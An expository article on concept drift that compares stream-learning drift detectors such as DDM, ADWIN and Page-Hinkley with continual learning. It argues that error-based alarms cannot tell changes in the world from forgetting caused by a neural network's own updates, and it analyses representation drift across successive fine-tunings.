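# Concept drift when the learner changes as well as the world

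## What stream learning assumes about the learner

Most machine learning starts from a fixed collection of examples. A developer fits a model to part of the collection, tests it on the rest and deploys it. Stream learning is for cases where examples keep arriving, as with electricity demand, card payments or incoming mail. The patterns a model learned last year may no longer hold, which is called concept drift. Since the 1980s, researchers have developed many methods for detecting concept drift and updating models afterwards.

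Stream learning methods assume that the model becomes outdated because the world changes. This assumption suits a small classifier that someone retrains from time to time, but it suits a large neural network less well, because a network that keeps learning also changes how it represents its inputs. How much of the older toolkit still works for such a network depends on what those methods assume about the learner.

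### Streams, and how to test a model on one

*Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) defines a data stream as a mode of access to data in which an algorithm receives one instance at a time, in order of arrival, from a sequence with no known end. When the task is to predict labels (the correct answers), there are two streams, one of inputs that need a prediction and one of inputs paired with their labels. The labeled stream runs at least one step behind, because if a label had already arrived, there would be nothing to predict.

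In an invented example, an assistant sorts the messages on a chat service into harmful and harmless, giving a verdict on each as it arrives. Human reviewers later record the right answer for some of the messages, and every week the developers update the assistant on the newly reviewed ones. The reviewers are the labeler here, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the answers that count as correct.

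With a fixed collection, a developer can pick test examples at random. In a stream, random selection would mix future examples with past ones, so stream researchers use test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation. Each example tests the model before training it, and the evaluator keeps a running total of the mistakes. A total over the whole stream can hide a recent collapse if the model did well for a long time before it, so many evaluators count only recent mistakes or give old ones less weight. The resulting score measures how the model does on the examples arriving now, but doesn't measure how this week's assistant would handle last year's messages.

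### What drifts, in the standard account

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of an input x and its label y. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as a difference between the joint distributions at two times, P₀(x, y) ≠ P₁(x, y). Recent work keeps this definition. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds a start and an end point to each drift, because a change can be sudden or take a long time.

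The joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Real drift is a change in P(y|x). Gama and colleagues illustrate it with a reader who wants only the relevant articles from a stream of property news. While the reader is looking for somewhere to live, articles about dwelling houses are relevant and those about holiday homes are not. When the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the labels swap, though the kinds of article may not have changed. Virtual drift is a change in P(x) alone. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise cars from sunny days only and is then used in rain and snow, although what counts as a car hasn't changed.

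Real drift makes some of the model's old answers wrong. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, illustrate this with two numerical features, where the boundary between the classes moves from x₁ + x₂ = 8 to x₁ + x₂ = 9. A model that had learned the first boundary exactly would now misclassify only the points between the two lines. Virtual drift, in the common sense used here, is a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged. Because the boundary doesn't move, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) treats a response to virtual drift as optional. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, think the literature has treated this superficially. If many new data points fall in a region where the model had seen only a few examples, its rough estimate of the boundary there causes more errors, and the model needs an update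 even though the true boundary never moved. They also point out that researchers have used "virtual drift" in several incompatible ways.

Gama and colleagues describe a loop in which the model makes a prediction and the true label arrives some time later. The system then scores the prediction, checks whether performance has worsened, and either updates the model or leaves it alone. The check is often a statistical test on the error rate, though some detectors compare incoming data with older data instead. When the test detects a change, the system may retrain on a window of recent examples and drop the older ones, or delete the model and start again. It may also keep an ensemble, a group of models that vote, and replace the members that have begun to do badly. Some methods skip the test and simply forget old data at a steady rate. Read and Žliobaitė observe that stream researchers treat models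 as expendable and reset them more readily than they adapt them. They also say that the decision trees these researchers favour suffer from "catastrophic remembering", a failure to forget an old concept.

### Models that compute their own features

A classic stream method receives each input as a short list of ready-made features. For the message assistant, these could be the length of the message, the number of words from a fixed list of insults, and the age of the sender's account. An update can change how much weight the insult count gets, but not what the count measures.

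A neural network learns its own features in training instead of using ones that people chose. The encoder is the part of the network that computes these features. It turns an input into a representation, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the later layers use that vector to classify the message as harmful or not. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new examples, and it changes the encoder as well as the later layers unless the developers freeze the encoder. The same message can therefore produce a different vector after a weekly update.

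Continual learning is the study of models, usually neural networks, that train on one body of material after another and should keep what they learned earlier. The field began with the observation that they often forget it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cossu and colleagues show the effect with handwritten digits. Their network had to tell odd digits from even ones, but it trained on one pair at a time, each with one odd and one even digit. After each pair, they tested it on held-out images of every pair so far. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 is no better than chance. A network that was simply fine-tuned on each new pair averaged 0.46, and its score on earlier pairs fell by 0.77 on average as it learned later ones. A network that also rehearsed old images from a memory of 500 averaged 0.94 and lost only 0.04. The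 Adaptive Random Forest, a well-known stream method, scored 0.40, slightly worse than the fine-tuned network.

In a second run the digits stayed the same and the rule changed: first odd or even, say, then above four or not, then multiple of three or not. That is real drift, and every method ended between 0.24 and 0.27. Rehearsal now got in the way, because the stored images carried labels from rules no longer in force. So the remedy for forgetting depends on the old answers still being right. (The poor averages are no surprise, since no single model can satisfy contradictory rules without knowing which of them applies.)

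Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues (2024) remark in *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* that stream learning and continual learning "have rarely interacted". Stream researchers had fast data, tight limits on memory and time, and a need for an answer at any moment, so they preferred light statistical models that process each example once. Continual-learning researchers, by contrast, worked on images and text with deep networks, which need many passes over large batches and take too much computation to discard and retrain. Read and Žliobaitė suggest that such networks were slow to catch on for streams because they are awkward to tune online and the usual stream benchmarks have too few features to show their strengths.

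Each field also left out the hard part of the other's problem. Continual-learning experiments commonly give the learner the boundaries between tasks, so it has no changes to detect, and according to Cossu and colleagues these experiments rarely include real drift. Stream experiments usually measure only current performance, so they don't reveal forgetting. The message assistant has to handle both forgetting and real drift, because its network is too costly to rebuild every week and its users' sense of what is harmful can change.

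### Two places to look for change

A comparison can reveal drift in the world or drift in the learner, depending on what the observer holds fixed. Drift in the world is a change over time in the data or in P(y|x), with the model held fixed. Suppose the developers store an unchanged copy of January's assistant, a snapshot, and run it on the reviewed messages from January and from June. If it does worse on June's, the messages or their labels have changed, because the assistant has not. Drift in the learner is a change in the model's representation or in what it treats as an instance of a category, measured on fixed inputs. To look for it, the developers run both January's assistant and June's on January's messages. Any difference comes from the updates. In symbols, if f₀ and f₁ are the two versions of the model, comparing P₀ with P₁ under a single f can reveal drift in the world, and comparing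 f₀(x) with f₁(x) over a single set of inputs can reveal drift in the learner.

The second comparison can give different results at the encoder's output and at the final verdict. The encoder's vectors may change a good deal while every verdict stays the same.

Drift in the learner is not in itself a fault. It occurs when an update correctly follows a real drift, and when the learner learns more about a subject that has not changed. The forgetting in the digit experiment was harmful because odd and even meant the same throughout. Cossu and colleagues measured it appropriately for this purpose, by testing the learner on the same held-out images after each stage. However, a drop in accuracy reveals only changes that made the learner's answers worse according to fixed labels.

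Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, come close to naming such changes. They propose the term "criterion drift" for cases where the data stay the same but the learning objective changes, as when an agent that learns from rewards switches from exploring its surroundings to exploiting the rewards it has found. They argue that the algorithm should always have the information that this drift has occurred, because its own choices cause it. The algorithm gets no such information when a representation shifts as a by-product of fine-tuning.

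The word "concept" is ambiguous here. Read and Žliobaitė define a concept as "a real, but unobservable, process" that generates the data, and they note that a classifier's decision boundary is not a necessary part of it. Lesort and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the relation between inputs and targets. Under both definitions the concept is in the world, and a model can at best approximate it. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks place the concept in the model. A language model's concept of harm may then be a direction in its representation, or whatever the model actually classifies as harmful. Cossu and colleagues briefly do the same when they write that a network must keep adjusting "its idea of what an even or odd digit is".

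The target concept is the relation in the world between inputs and correct labels, P(y|x). The learned concept is what the model treats as an instance of a category, as shown by its boundary, its internal direction or its verdicts. A stream researcher who reports concept drift means that the data or the target concept changed. Someone from the other literature could take this to mean that the learned concept changed, and both may be true of a model that updates every week. Value concepts are learned concepts with evaluative content, such as harm, honesty or fairness, and it is less clear what their target concepts would be.

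### Four assumptions

The detect-and-adapt loop gives a straightforward reading of events if four things hold:

1. The representation is fixed, or someone rebuilds it on purpose.
2. A rise in error is evidence about the world.
3. Labels come from a source that does not itself drift.
4. The world changes independently of the learner.

Stream researchers have questioned all of these assumptions, some more than others. The assumption of a fixed representation is the deepest, because it is part of the usual picture of a stream. In Read and Žliobaitė's account, the process that delivers the data converts it into a standard feature vector before the learning algorithm receives it. There are exceptions. Cossu and colleagues list several neural methods for streams, though they say the use of these methods there is still poorly investigated. Lu and colleagues describe a network that adds hidden nodes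 when its error rate rises, which is a fair example of deliberate rebuilding. Gama and colleagues mention that the vocabulary itself changes in sentiment classification, so the feature set may need updating. Even so, in the digit experiment every learner received each image as 30 numbers from a separate program, which the experimenters had fitted beforehand to the whole dataset. They had a good reason, which was to compare trees and networks fairly, but it meant that the first representation of the inputs could not change.

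Error depends on both the model and the data it receives. A jump in error points to the data if the model is fixed, but it could also come from the model if a recent update may have damaged it. Read and Žliobaitė note that error may stay level or even fall under drift, so the two are at most correlated. Similarly, Lu and colleagues point out that error-based detectors measure the learner's performance, not the concept. Error that rises without drift gets less space in these surveys, though Gama and colleagues accept that a rise may come from noise or a small deficiency in the model.

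Late and missing labels are a familiar problem. Gama and colleagues note that in credit scoring the true label may take a year to arrive, and that feedback can be unreliable, biased or costly. Read and Žliobaitė argue that a fully automatic supply of labels cannot exist outside forecasting, where the passing of time provides the answer. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) shows that a detector with access only to the inputs can find a change in P(x), with or without real drift, but cannot find a change in P(y|x) alone.

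A change in the labeler's standard is a separate problem, which the formal definition tends to hide because in practice the incoming labels determine P(y|x). If the reviewers grow stricter about sarcasm, the data show real drift, exactly as they would if sarcasm had become more harmful. Sometimes it is right to count such a change as real drift. A reader of property news decides what is relevant to them, and Gama and colleagues likewise class it as real drift when people change their minds about which mail is spam. But for film recommendation, their sources of change also include a viewer's shifting perception of the rating scale and a different member of the household doing the rating. In those cases the labels could change even if the films and the tastes stayed the same. No single reader's preference determines whether a message is harmful, and often no later event settles the question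 either.

The assumption that the world is independent of the learner has drawn the most direct challenge. Read and Žliobaitė describe models in ordinary prediction tasks as "passive", meaning that their outputs do not affect later data in the stream. Spam filters are a counterexample, since spammers adapt to them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls changes caused by a deployed model's predictions performative drift and all other changes intrinsic drift, and allows that one stream may contain both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms endogenous and exogenous shifts, and gives an ageing population as an example of the latter. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which repeated retraining in response to performative drift eventually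 settles, under strict assumptions, on a model that needs no further retraining.

A learner can influence its data without changing the target concept. Read and Žliobaitė give the example of a self-driving vehicle that speeds up, which changes what its sensors will detect next but not the physics of the road. But Gama and colleagues warn that when a system's outputs affect its later data, researchers can't evaluate drift handling by replaying historical records, the usual way to compare methods, because a different model would have led to different records. The message assistant has this problem. Senders learn which wordings get through, so next week's messages depend partly on last week's verdicts. If reviewers see the assistant's verdict before recording their own, it may also influence the labels meant to correct the assistant.

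## How error-monitoring detectors conclude that the world has changed

An error-monitoring detector receives a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one. It raises an alarm when the 1s become clearly more frequent, and stream researchers usually take the alarm to mean that the data have changed. That conclusion also depends on an assumption about how learners behave, which a network that forgets may not satisfy.

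### The Drift Detection Method

A standard detector of this kind is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It works like the control charts that factories use to notice when a production process is going wrong.

After i examples, DDM computes the running error p_i, the share of predictions so far that were wrong. If every prediction has the same independent chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of p_i is s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i), which shrinks as examples accumulate. DDM also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest. It then compares the current sum with two lines:

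- Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- Alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

Gama, Medas and colleagues give the warning line a confidence level of 95% and the alarm line 99%, using a normal approximation for more than 30 examples. When the error reaches the warning line, DDM starts storing incoming examples. If the error falls back, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the current model. If the error reaches the alarm line, DDM trains a new model using only the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm.

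DDM worked well on the problems they chose. On an artificial stream in which all the labels swap, a neural network ended with an error of 0.489 without DDM and 0.019 with it. A perceptron, a much simpler linear classifier, gained little, and on three of the eight artificial streams it did slightly worse with DDM. They also tested it on Australian electricity prices, where nobody knew when the drifts occurred. A decision tree trained on the period DDM selected had an error of 0.104 on the last day, against 0.187 for a tree trained on all the earlier data. The best of the 134 training periods they tried by brute force also gave 0.104.

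### One alarm with two possible causes

Suppose the message assistant was wrong on 100 of its first 1,000 reviewed messages, and p + s is at its lowest at that point. Then p_min is 0.10, s_min is √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, and the alarm line is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095 = 0.1285. Over the next 500 messages the assistant is wrong on 100, an error rate of 0.20. The running error is now 200/1,500 ≈ 0.133 and s is about 0.0088. Their sum is 0.142, which is above the alarm line, so DDM has already raised the alarm. If the mistakes are evenly spread, the warning comes after about 105 of the 500 messages and the alarm after about 240. The replacement assistant would train on the roughly 130 messages between the two.

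Senders may have adopted coded insults that were new to the assistant. Or the developers may have fine-tuned it on a large batch of financial scams, causing it to lose some of what it had learned about insults, while senders kept writing the same kinds of message and reviewers kept judging them the same way. In both cases the assistant is wrong on 100 messages out of 1,000 and then on 100 out of 500. DDM receives the same numbers, so p, s, the alarm line and the timing of the alarm are identical.

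Write E(f, P) for the error rate of model f on data from distribution P, with f₀ and P₀ for the earlier period and f₁ and P₁ for the later one. The change in error is then the sum of two terms:

E(f₁, P₁) − E(f₀, P₀) = [E(f₀, P₁) − E(f₀, P₀)] + [E(f₁, P₁) − E(f₀, P₁)]

The first bracket is the world term, the extra error that the old model would make on the new data. The second is the learner term, the change in error on the new data caused by the update. The rise of 0.10 comes entirely from the world term in the coded-insults example and entirely from the learner term in the scam-batch example. The same rise could also combine a world term of 0.15 with a learner term of −0.05, if the update removed some of the extra error. DDM estimates only the total, so separating the terms requires a further comparison, such as one with a stored snapshot.

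### The premise that error falls in a stable world

Gama, Medas and colleagues use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model from learning theory to justify inferring drift from a rise in error. They take the model to show that if the distribution is stationary, a learner's error falls as it sees more examples and tends towards the lowest error any classifier could achieve. A significant rise in error therefore suggests that the distribution has changed. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) gives the same rationale for performance-based detectors in general.

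The argument is valid if error falls or levels off in a stable world. PAC results apply to a learner that chooses its model using all the examples so far, where those examples are drawn independently from the distribution it will face. More examples then steadily lower an upper bound on its error, though the error itself can fluctuate. The fine-tuned assistant doesn't meet these conditions. After the scam update, its weights may reflect the scams more than the thousands of messages before them, and the scams were not a random sample of the service's traffic. The assistant has seen more examples but is worse at recognising insults, so its error rises even though the world is stable.

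The 2004 experiments were unlikely to reveal forgetting. The experimenters tested a neural network, but on small problems with few features, and they mixed positive and negative examples within each stable stretch "to ensure a stable learning environment". In their main check for false alarms, they ran DDM with a decision tree on census data from a single point in time, and it raised no alarms. They concluded that the method is independent of the learning algorithm. DDM can monitor any classifier, but what its alarms mean still depends on the learner.

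In their later survey, Gama and colleagues allow that errors in the warning zone may come from a small deficiency in the model. Past the alarm line, they no longer mention this possibility and say that the errors come, with high probability, from a different distribution. But serious forgetting causes more errors than mild forgetting, so it is more likely to cross the alarm line. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) notes that error-based methods also detect problems in the data or inference pipeline, which is useful to an operator but does not identify the cause of an alarm.

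The choice of learner can change how often a detector raises false alarms, even without forgetting. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, call the learner an "observational instrument" because detectors infer drift from its performance. They ran DDM on one gradually drifting stream with different learners. DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms with Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, but only 1,408 with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. For benchmarking, they replace the learner with a grid that predicts the most common recent label in each cell, so that every detector receives its signal from the same simple source. This makes sense for comparing detectors, but the developers of the message assistant can't do the same, because they want to know about the assistant itself.

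### ADWIN and Page-Hinkley

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a detector that Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window W of recent numbers, such as the assistant's zeros and ones, and looks for a place to split it into an older part and a newer part with clearly different averages. As Gama and colleagues describe it, ADWIN drops the older part when the averages differ by more than

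ε = √((1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ))

where |W| is the length of the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ is a confidence parameter that the user sets. If either part is short, the threshold is high. With 2,000 items in each part and δ = 0.05 it is below 0.08, so a rise in error from 0.10 to 0.20 is enough for a cut. The window grows while the average is steady and shrinks after it changes.

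Bifet and Gavaldà proved that if the expected value of the monitored numbers is constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN cuts at any given step is at most δ. The numbers must be independent and lie within a known range, but can follow any distribution. This bound limits false alarms, meaning cuts made when the mean has not moved. In the scam example the mean rose from 0.10 to 0.20, so a cut would count as a correct detection even though the world had not changed. The guarantee doesn't cover what caused the mean to move. Monitoring the inputs instead of the errors avoids this problem only while the inputs don't pass through a changing encoder.

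The Page-Hinkley test keeps a cumulative sum. For each new number, it adds the difference from the running mean, minus a small allowance, and it raises an alarm when the sum exceeds its lowest point by more than a threshold λ. With an allowance of 0.005, the 500 bad messages raise the sum by about 38, which triggers an alarm if λ is 30 but not if it is 50. Gama and colleagues note that a larger λ means fewer false alarms but more missed changes. The sum is the same whether the mistakes came from new insults or from forgetting.

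### When distribution, boundary and loss come apart

Changes in error would be unreliable evidence of changes in the world even if learners never forgot. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several events that the detect-and-adapt loop tends to treat as one: the distribution changes; the best decision boundary available to a given type of model changes; retraining on new data produces a better model; and the loss of an existing model, a numerical measure of its errors, rises.

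If reviewers start making more random mistakes, the distribution changes and the assistant's loss rises, but the best boundary stays where it was, so retraining gains nothing. The loss can also stay the same when the best boundary moves. Suppose the assistant's boundary is initially correct and reviewers mislabel 10% of messages at random, so its measured error is 0.10. Later the reviewers stop making mistakes, but the true boundary moves so that the assistant now misclassifies one message in ten. Its measured error is still 0.10, so no error monitor would detect the change, although retraining could reduce the error to zero.

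The best boundary can also move while the rule stays the same. Hinder and colleagues use a problem in which the label depends on whether two features have the same sign. If one feature is always negative in the old data and always positive in the new data, a linear model has to reverse its predictions, although P(y|x) never changed. They prove that this mismatch disappears for a sufficiently flexible class of models that predict probabilities and minimise squared error, so that real drift occurs exactly when no single model in the class can do well in both periods.

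Monitoring error is provably justified if the lowest achievable loss stays constant and the learner is consistent, meaning that with enough data it gets arbitrarily close to the best model in its class. Under these conditions, a model trained on the old data does worse on the new data exactly when retraining would help. If the lowest achievable loss varies, monitoring error can cause both false alarms and missed changes.

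This theorem compares the loss of one fixed model in two periods, so it corresponds to the world term in the equation above. If an assistant updates between those periods, its running error also includes the learner term. A network that loses old knowledge as more data arrive is not consistent, and Hinder and colleagues show that without consistency, the links between a change in the best model and the benefit of retraining no longer hold.

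Their experiments with eight kinds of model and eleven datasets support the theory. A change in the inputs alone significantly lowered accuracy in almost every combination, so even a real drop in a fixed model's accuracy need not mean that the target concept changed. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), which applies drift detectors to water networks, calls the relation between loss and drift "rather loose". An overly simple model's loss may not reflect a real drift, and it may change because of something irrelevant, such as a new ratio between the classes.

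### Resetting a model that has forgotten

After an alarm, DDM trains a new model on the examples since the warning, and ADWIN drops the older part of its window. This makes sense if the older examples are out of date. But if the assistant forgot about insults because of the scam batch, those examples are still correct, and it needs them to recover. In the digit experiment by Cossu and colleagues, rehearsing old images prevented most of the forgetting. A DDM reset would discard about 1,100 correctly labeled messages and keep about 130. If the forgotten insults make up one message in 50, the new assistant would train on only two or three of them.

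A shorter window can also prolong the problem. Gama and colleagues warn that short training windows reduce accuracy in stable periods. For a network that keeps learning, a short window concentrates each update on recent data, which is how the forgetting began. The assistant gradually forgets how to handle the kinds of message missing from the window, makes mistakes when they return, and sets off another alarm. Common implementations of DDM also clear p_min and s_min after a reset. If the new assistant settles at an error of 0.15, that becomes the baseline, and the detector has no record that the previous assistant's error was 0.10.

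Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, measured how resets affect error. They generated 500 short streams from each of four standard generators. Every stream had one abrupt real drift in the middle. They paired each of three kinds of learner with each of three detectors, including ADWIN. The learner updated continuously and was reset completely whenever its detector raised an alarm. In 26 of the 36 combinations of stream type, learner and detector, more false alarms went with higher error. In two, both with ADWIN, more false alarms went with lower error, and the other eight showed no significant relation.

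Correct alarms could also hurt. On the streams with the mildest drift, runs where the detector caught the drift had higher error than runs where it missed it. Resets clearly helped on streams where the labels flipped, and earlier detection was usually better there.

None of these learners was a deep network damaged by its own updates, so the figures measure how much needless resets harm models in reasonable condition. A reset would do less harm to an assistant that was already damaged. If the recent messages covered every important kind of message, retraining the assistant on them might be better than leaving it alone. Still, going back to last week's snapshot, or mixing older messages into the next update, would probably preserve more of what it knew.

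The same repairs would often be wrong after a real drift. Bayram and colleagues describe the general conflict between keeping relevant knowledge and replacing outdated knowledge as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Forgetting calls for more old data, while real drift often calls for less, so an alarm that can't distinguish them is a poor basis for choosing the repair.

### When the error stays flat

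A detector can also miss large changes. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that the target concept can change without affecting a model's error rate. This happens whenever the model becomes right on as many inputs as it becomes wrong on. For a fixed model that would be a coincidence, but a learner that keeps adapting to its labels can routinely produce a flat error rate.

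Suppose the reviewers slowly become more tolerant of sarcastic insults. Each week for 20 weeks, they reclassify another 0.5% of messages from harmful to harmless, and each update teaches the assistant the previous week's change. The assistant's error is then about 0.105 instead of 0.10. DDM never fires, except by chance, because the running error levels off and p + s keeps falling as messages accumulate. By the end, the reviewers have changed their standard for a tenth of all messages, and the error of January's snapshot could be as high as 0.20. In that case the world term is about 0.10, and the learner term has cancelled nearly all of it.

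In stream learning this normally counts as success, as it would for the reader of property news. But if the reviewers became tolerant because they were tired, the assistant has learned the effects of their tiredness. Its error rate won't show this, because errors are counted against the same reviewers' labels. The assistant can also start the shift. If reviewers see its verdicts first and tend to go along with them, an update that makes the assistant more lenient will make the labels more lenient too.

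This can also happen when a model's labels replace human labels. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate "inspector" model to supply most of the labels for drift detection. A standard detector such as DDM or Page-Hinkley then monitors how often the inspector disagrees with the deployed model. On a dataset from the telecoms company Ericsson, this method had 57.1% better precision than the previous best method of its type and needed 99% fewer human labels. Experts still label a small sample for retraining the inspector, which gives it some independent information. But if the inspector and the deployed model learned the same mistake, they would continue to agree and the detector would not raise an alarm.

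Forgetting can also go undetected simply because the forgotten material is rare. If a type of threat makes up 1% of messages and the assistant goes from always recognising it to never recognising it, the overall error rises from 0.10 to 0.11, which is still below the alarm line of 0.1285 in the worked example. Some detectors monitor the model's confidence instead of its mistakes and may detect changes that don't affect the error rate. But *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) points out that confidence also depends on the model and may not fully capture changes in the process that generates the data.

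### What the benchmarks contain

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compared 15 methods, each with Naive Bayes and with Hoeffding trees. Four were ensembles and eleven were single detectors, including ADWIN and RDDM, a close relative of DDM. The comparison did not include DDM itself or Page-Hinkley. Six of the eight streams were synthetic, with 40,000 examples and three drifts each. The drifts were abrupt in three of these streams and took 1,000 examples each in the other three. The remaining two streams were Australian electricity prices and a week of network traffic, and the drifts in both are unknown.

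They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are some of the averages with Hoeffding trees:

| Method | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDDM | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| ADWIN | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

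The single detectors were mostly hard to tell apart, and on some synthetic streams they left the learner close to chance. The Adaptive Random Forest did far better on those streams even though it uses ADWIN for its own alarms, so much of its advantage must come from having many trees and from how it replaces them. Khan and Sadaoui scored only the predictions, not the correct and false alarms, so their results don't show how often a detector was right that the world had changed.

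Their benchmark contains no known case of drift caused by the learner, because the experimenters put every known drift into the data, and the learners, Naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees, have no encoder that an update could disturb. The benchmark by Iovine and colleagues includes DDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley on 16 streams, but its annotated drifts are also all in the data. Testing the inference that the world has changed would require a stream whose distribution stays fixed and a network whose updates are known to damage it, so that any alarm interpreted as a change in the world would be false.

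## How a representation moves while a model keeps learning

Every input to a neural network passes through the same weights, so fine-tuning the message assistant on scams also changes its vectors for last year's insults. Whether the assistant still recognises those insults depends on which way the vectors moved and whether the classifier or stored average that uses the vectors has changed too.

### Two sources of change in a layer's output

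Much of what a network layer does is multiply the vectors it receives by a matrix of weights. If the rows of a matrix K are the vectors for several inputs, and W holds the weights, the layer's output is Y = KW. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, compares the outputs for the same inputs after an early update i and a later update t:

ΔY = K_i ΔW + ΔK W_t

Here Δ stands for the change between the two updates, so ΔW is the later weights minus the earlier ones.

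The first term is the effect of the layer's new weights on the vectors it used to receive. The second is the effect of changes in those vectors caused by updates to earlier layers. A layer's output for an old message can therefore change even if its own weights stay fixed.

Suppose an old message passes through a layer with two inputs and one output. At first the message arrives as the vector (1, 2) and the weights are (3, 1), so the output is 5. After some updates the message arrives as (2, 1) and the weights are (3, 2), so the output is 8. Applying the weight change to the old vector gives 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, and applying the vector change to the new weights gives 1 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 1, which add up to the rise of 3. The total is exact, but the two shares depend partly on a convention. Applying the weight change to the new vector and the vector change to the old weights would give shares of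 1 and 2 instead.

The first term is large when the weights change in directions that the old inputs use heavily. For example, scams and insults both address the reader directly, so an update that alters how the assistant processes direct address will affect both. Wu shows that a narrow update along a direction the old inputs use can do more harm than a broad update in directions they don't use. Some methods for editing language models allow only weight changes that preserve a layer's outputs for a stored set of old vectors. This makes the first term zero for those vectors, but updates to earlier layers can still change the vectors themselves.

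### How changes add up over many updates

For a single input, let v_j be the change that update j makes to the vector entering the network's last layer. The total drift e is the sum of these changes, and its squared length is

‖e‖² = Σ‖v_j‖² + 2Σ v_a · v_b

where the second sum runs over every pair of updates. The product v_a · v_b is positive when two changes point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. Suppose one week's update moves an insult's vector by 3 units and the next week's moves it by 4. The total drift is 7 if the directions match, 5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. With many updates of equal size, drift grows in proportion to their number when they are aligned, and only with its square root when they are all at right angles. If they keep reversing each other, it may hardly grow at all.

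A representation can therefore change a lot each week and still drift little over a year. It is more worrying for the assistant's developers when small weekly changes in the same direction add up to a large drift. They could miss this if they compare each week's version only with the previous week's, so they need an older snapshot too.

### When a verdict flips

The last layer turns its incoming vector into one score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins. Let u_y be the last layer's weights for the original answer y, and u_c its weights for a competitor c. The margin m is the score of y minus the score of c. If the last layer is frozen, a drift of e changes the margin by an exact amount:

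m_t = m_i + (u_y − u_c) · e

A classifier's label for an input changes when the margin, the current label's score minus the other label's score, falls below zero. Suppose the weights are (2, 0) for "harmful" and (0, 1) for "harmless", and an insult has the vector (1, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so the margin is 1. If the vector drifts by (−0.2, 0.7), the margin falls by 1.1 and the label changes to "harmless". A drift of (1, 2) is about three times as long, but it raises both scores by 2, so the margin stays at 1.

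Dividing the margin by the length of u_y − u_c gives a safe distance, which is about 0.45 here. A drift shorter than this can't flip the verdict, whatever its direction. A longer one can flip it, but only in some directions. Messages that the assistant only just classified correctly have small margins, so even a slight drift may flip their verdicts.

### Three places to store new learning

Wu applied this analysis to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 48 layers. The model learned seven tasks in a row, each from 5,000 examples. Each task was to produce inflected forms of words in a different language, starting with Northern Sami and Navajo. Wu kept the last layer frozen and compared three ways of updating the rest.

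One way changed only the model's N-gram memory, a table of 320 million rows that the model reads from at its second layer. The last two or three tokens (words or pieces of words) determine which rows it reads. The other two used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the existing weights throughout the network. With a shared adapter, Wu kept training the same extra weights on every task. With merged adapters, Wu trained a new set on each task and folded it into the model before the next task.

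Wu measured drift as the root-mean-square length of the change in the vectors, as a percentage of the earlier vectors' root-mean-square length. For general drift, Wu compared the final model with the original on maths and code problems that none of the tasks had used. For task drift, Wu compared the final model with the version that had just learned a task, using that task's inputs.

| | Memory table | Merged adapters | Shared adapter |
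|---|---|---|---|
| General drift, maths | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| General drift, code | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Average task drift | 39% | 30% | 38% |
| Average rise in loss on earlier tasks | 0.305 | 0.157 | 0.300 |
| Final accuracy over all seven tasks | 56.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |

The memory table had by far the lowest general drift. Its drift on maths was 25% after the first task and stayed between 21% and 26% afterwards, while the shared adapter's rose from 45% to 97%. The individual changes to the table's effects mostly cancelled out, though they were not especially small. The table's final squared drift on maths was 15% of the sum of the squared changes from each task, compared with 40% for merged adapters and 56% for the shared adapter.

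Low general drift did not prevent the model from forgetting earlier tasks. Loss on those tasks, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, rose as much with the memory table as with the shared adapter. Task drift tracked this rise much more closely. Across 18 combinations of task and method, the rank correlation between task drift and the rise in loss was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two had the same order. In a similar experiment on another model, Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.71.

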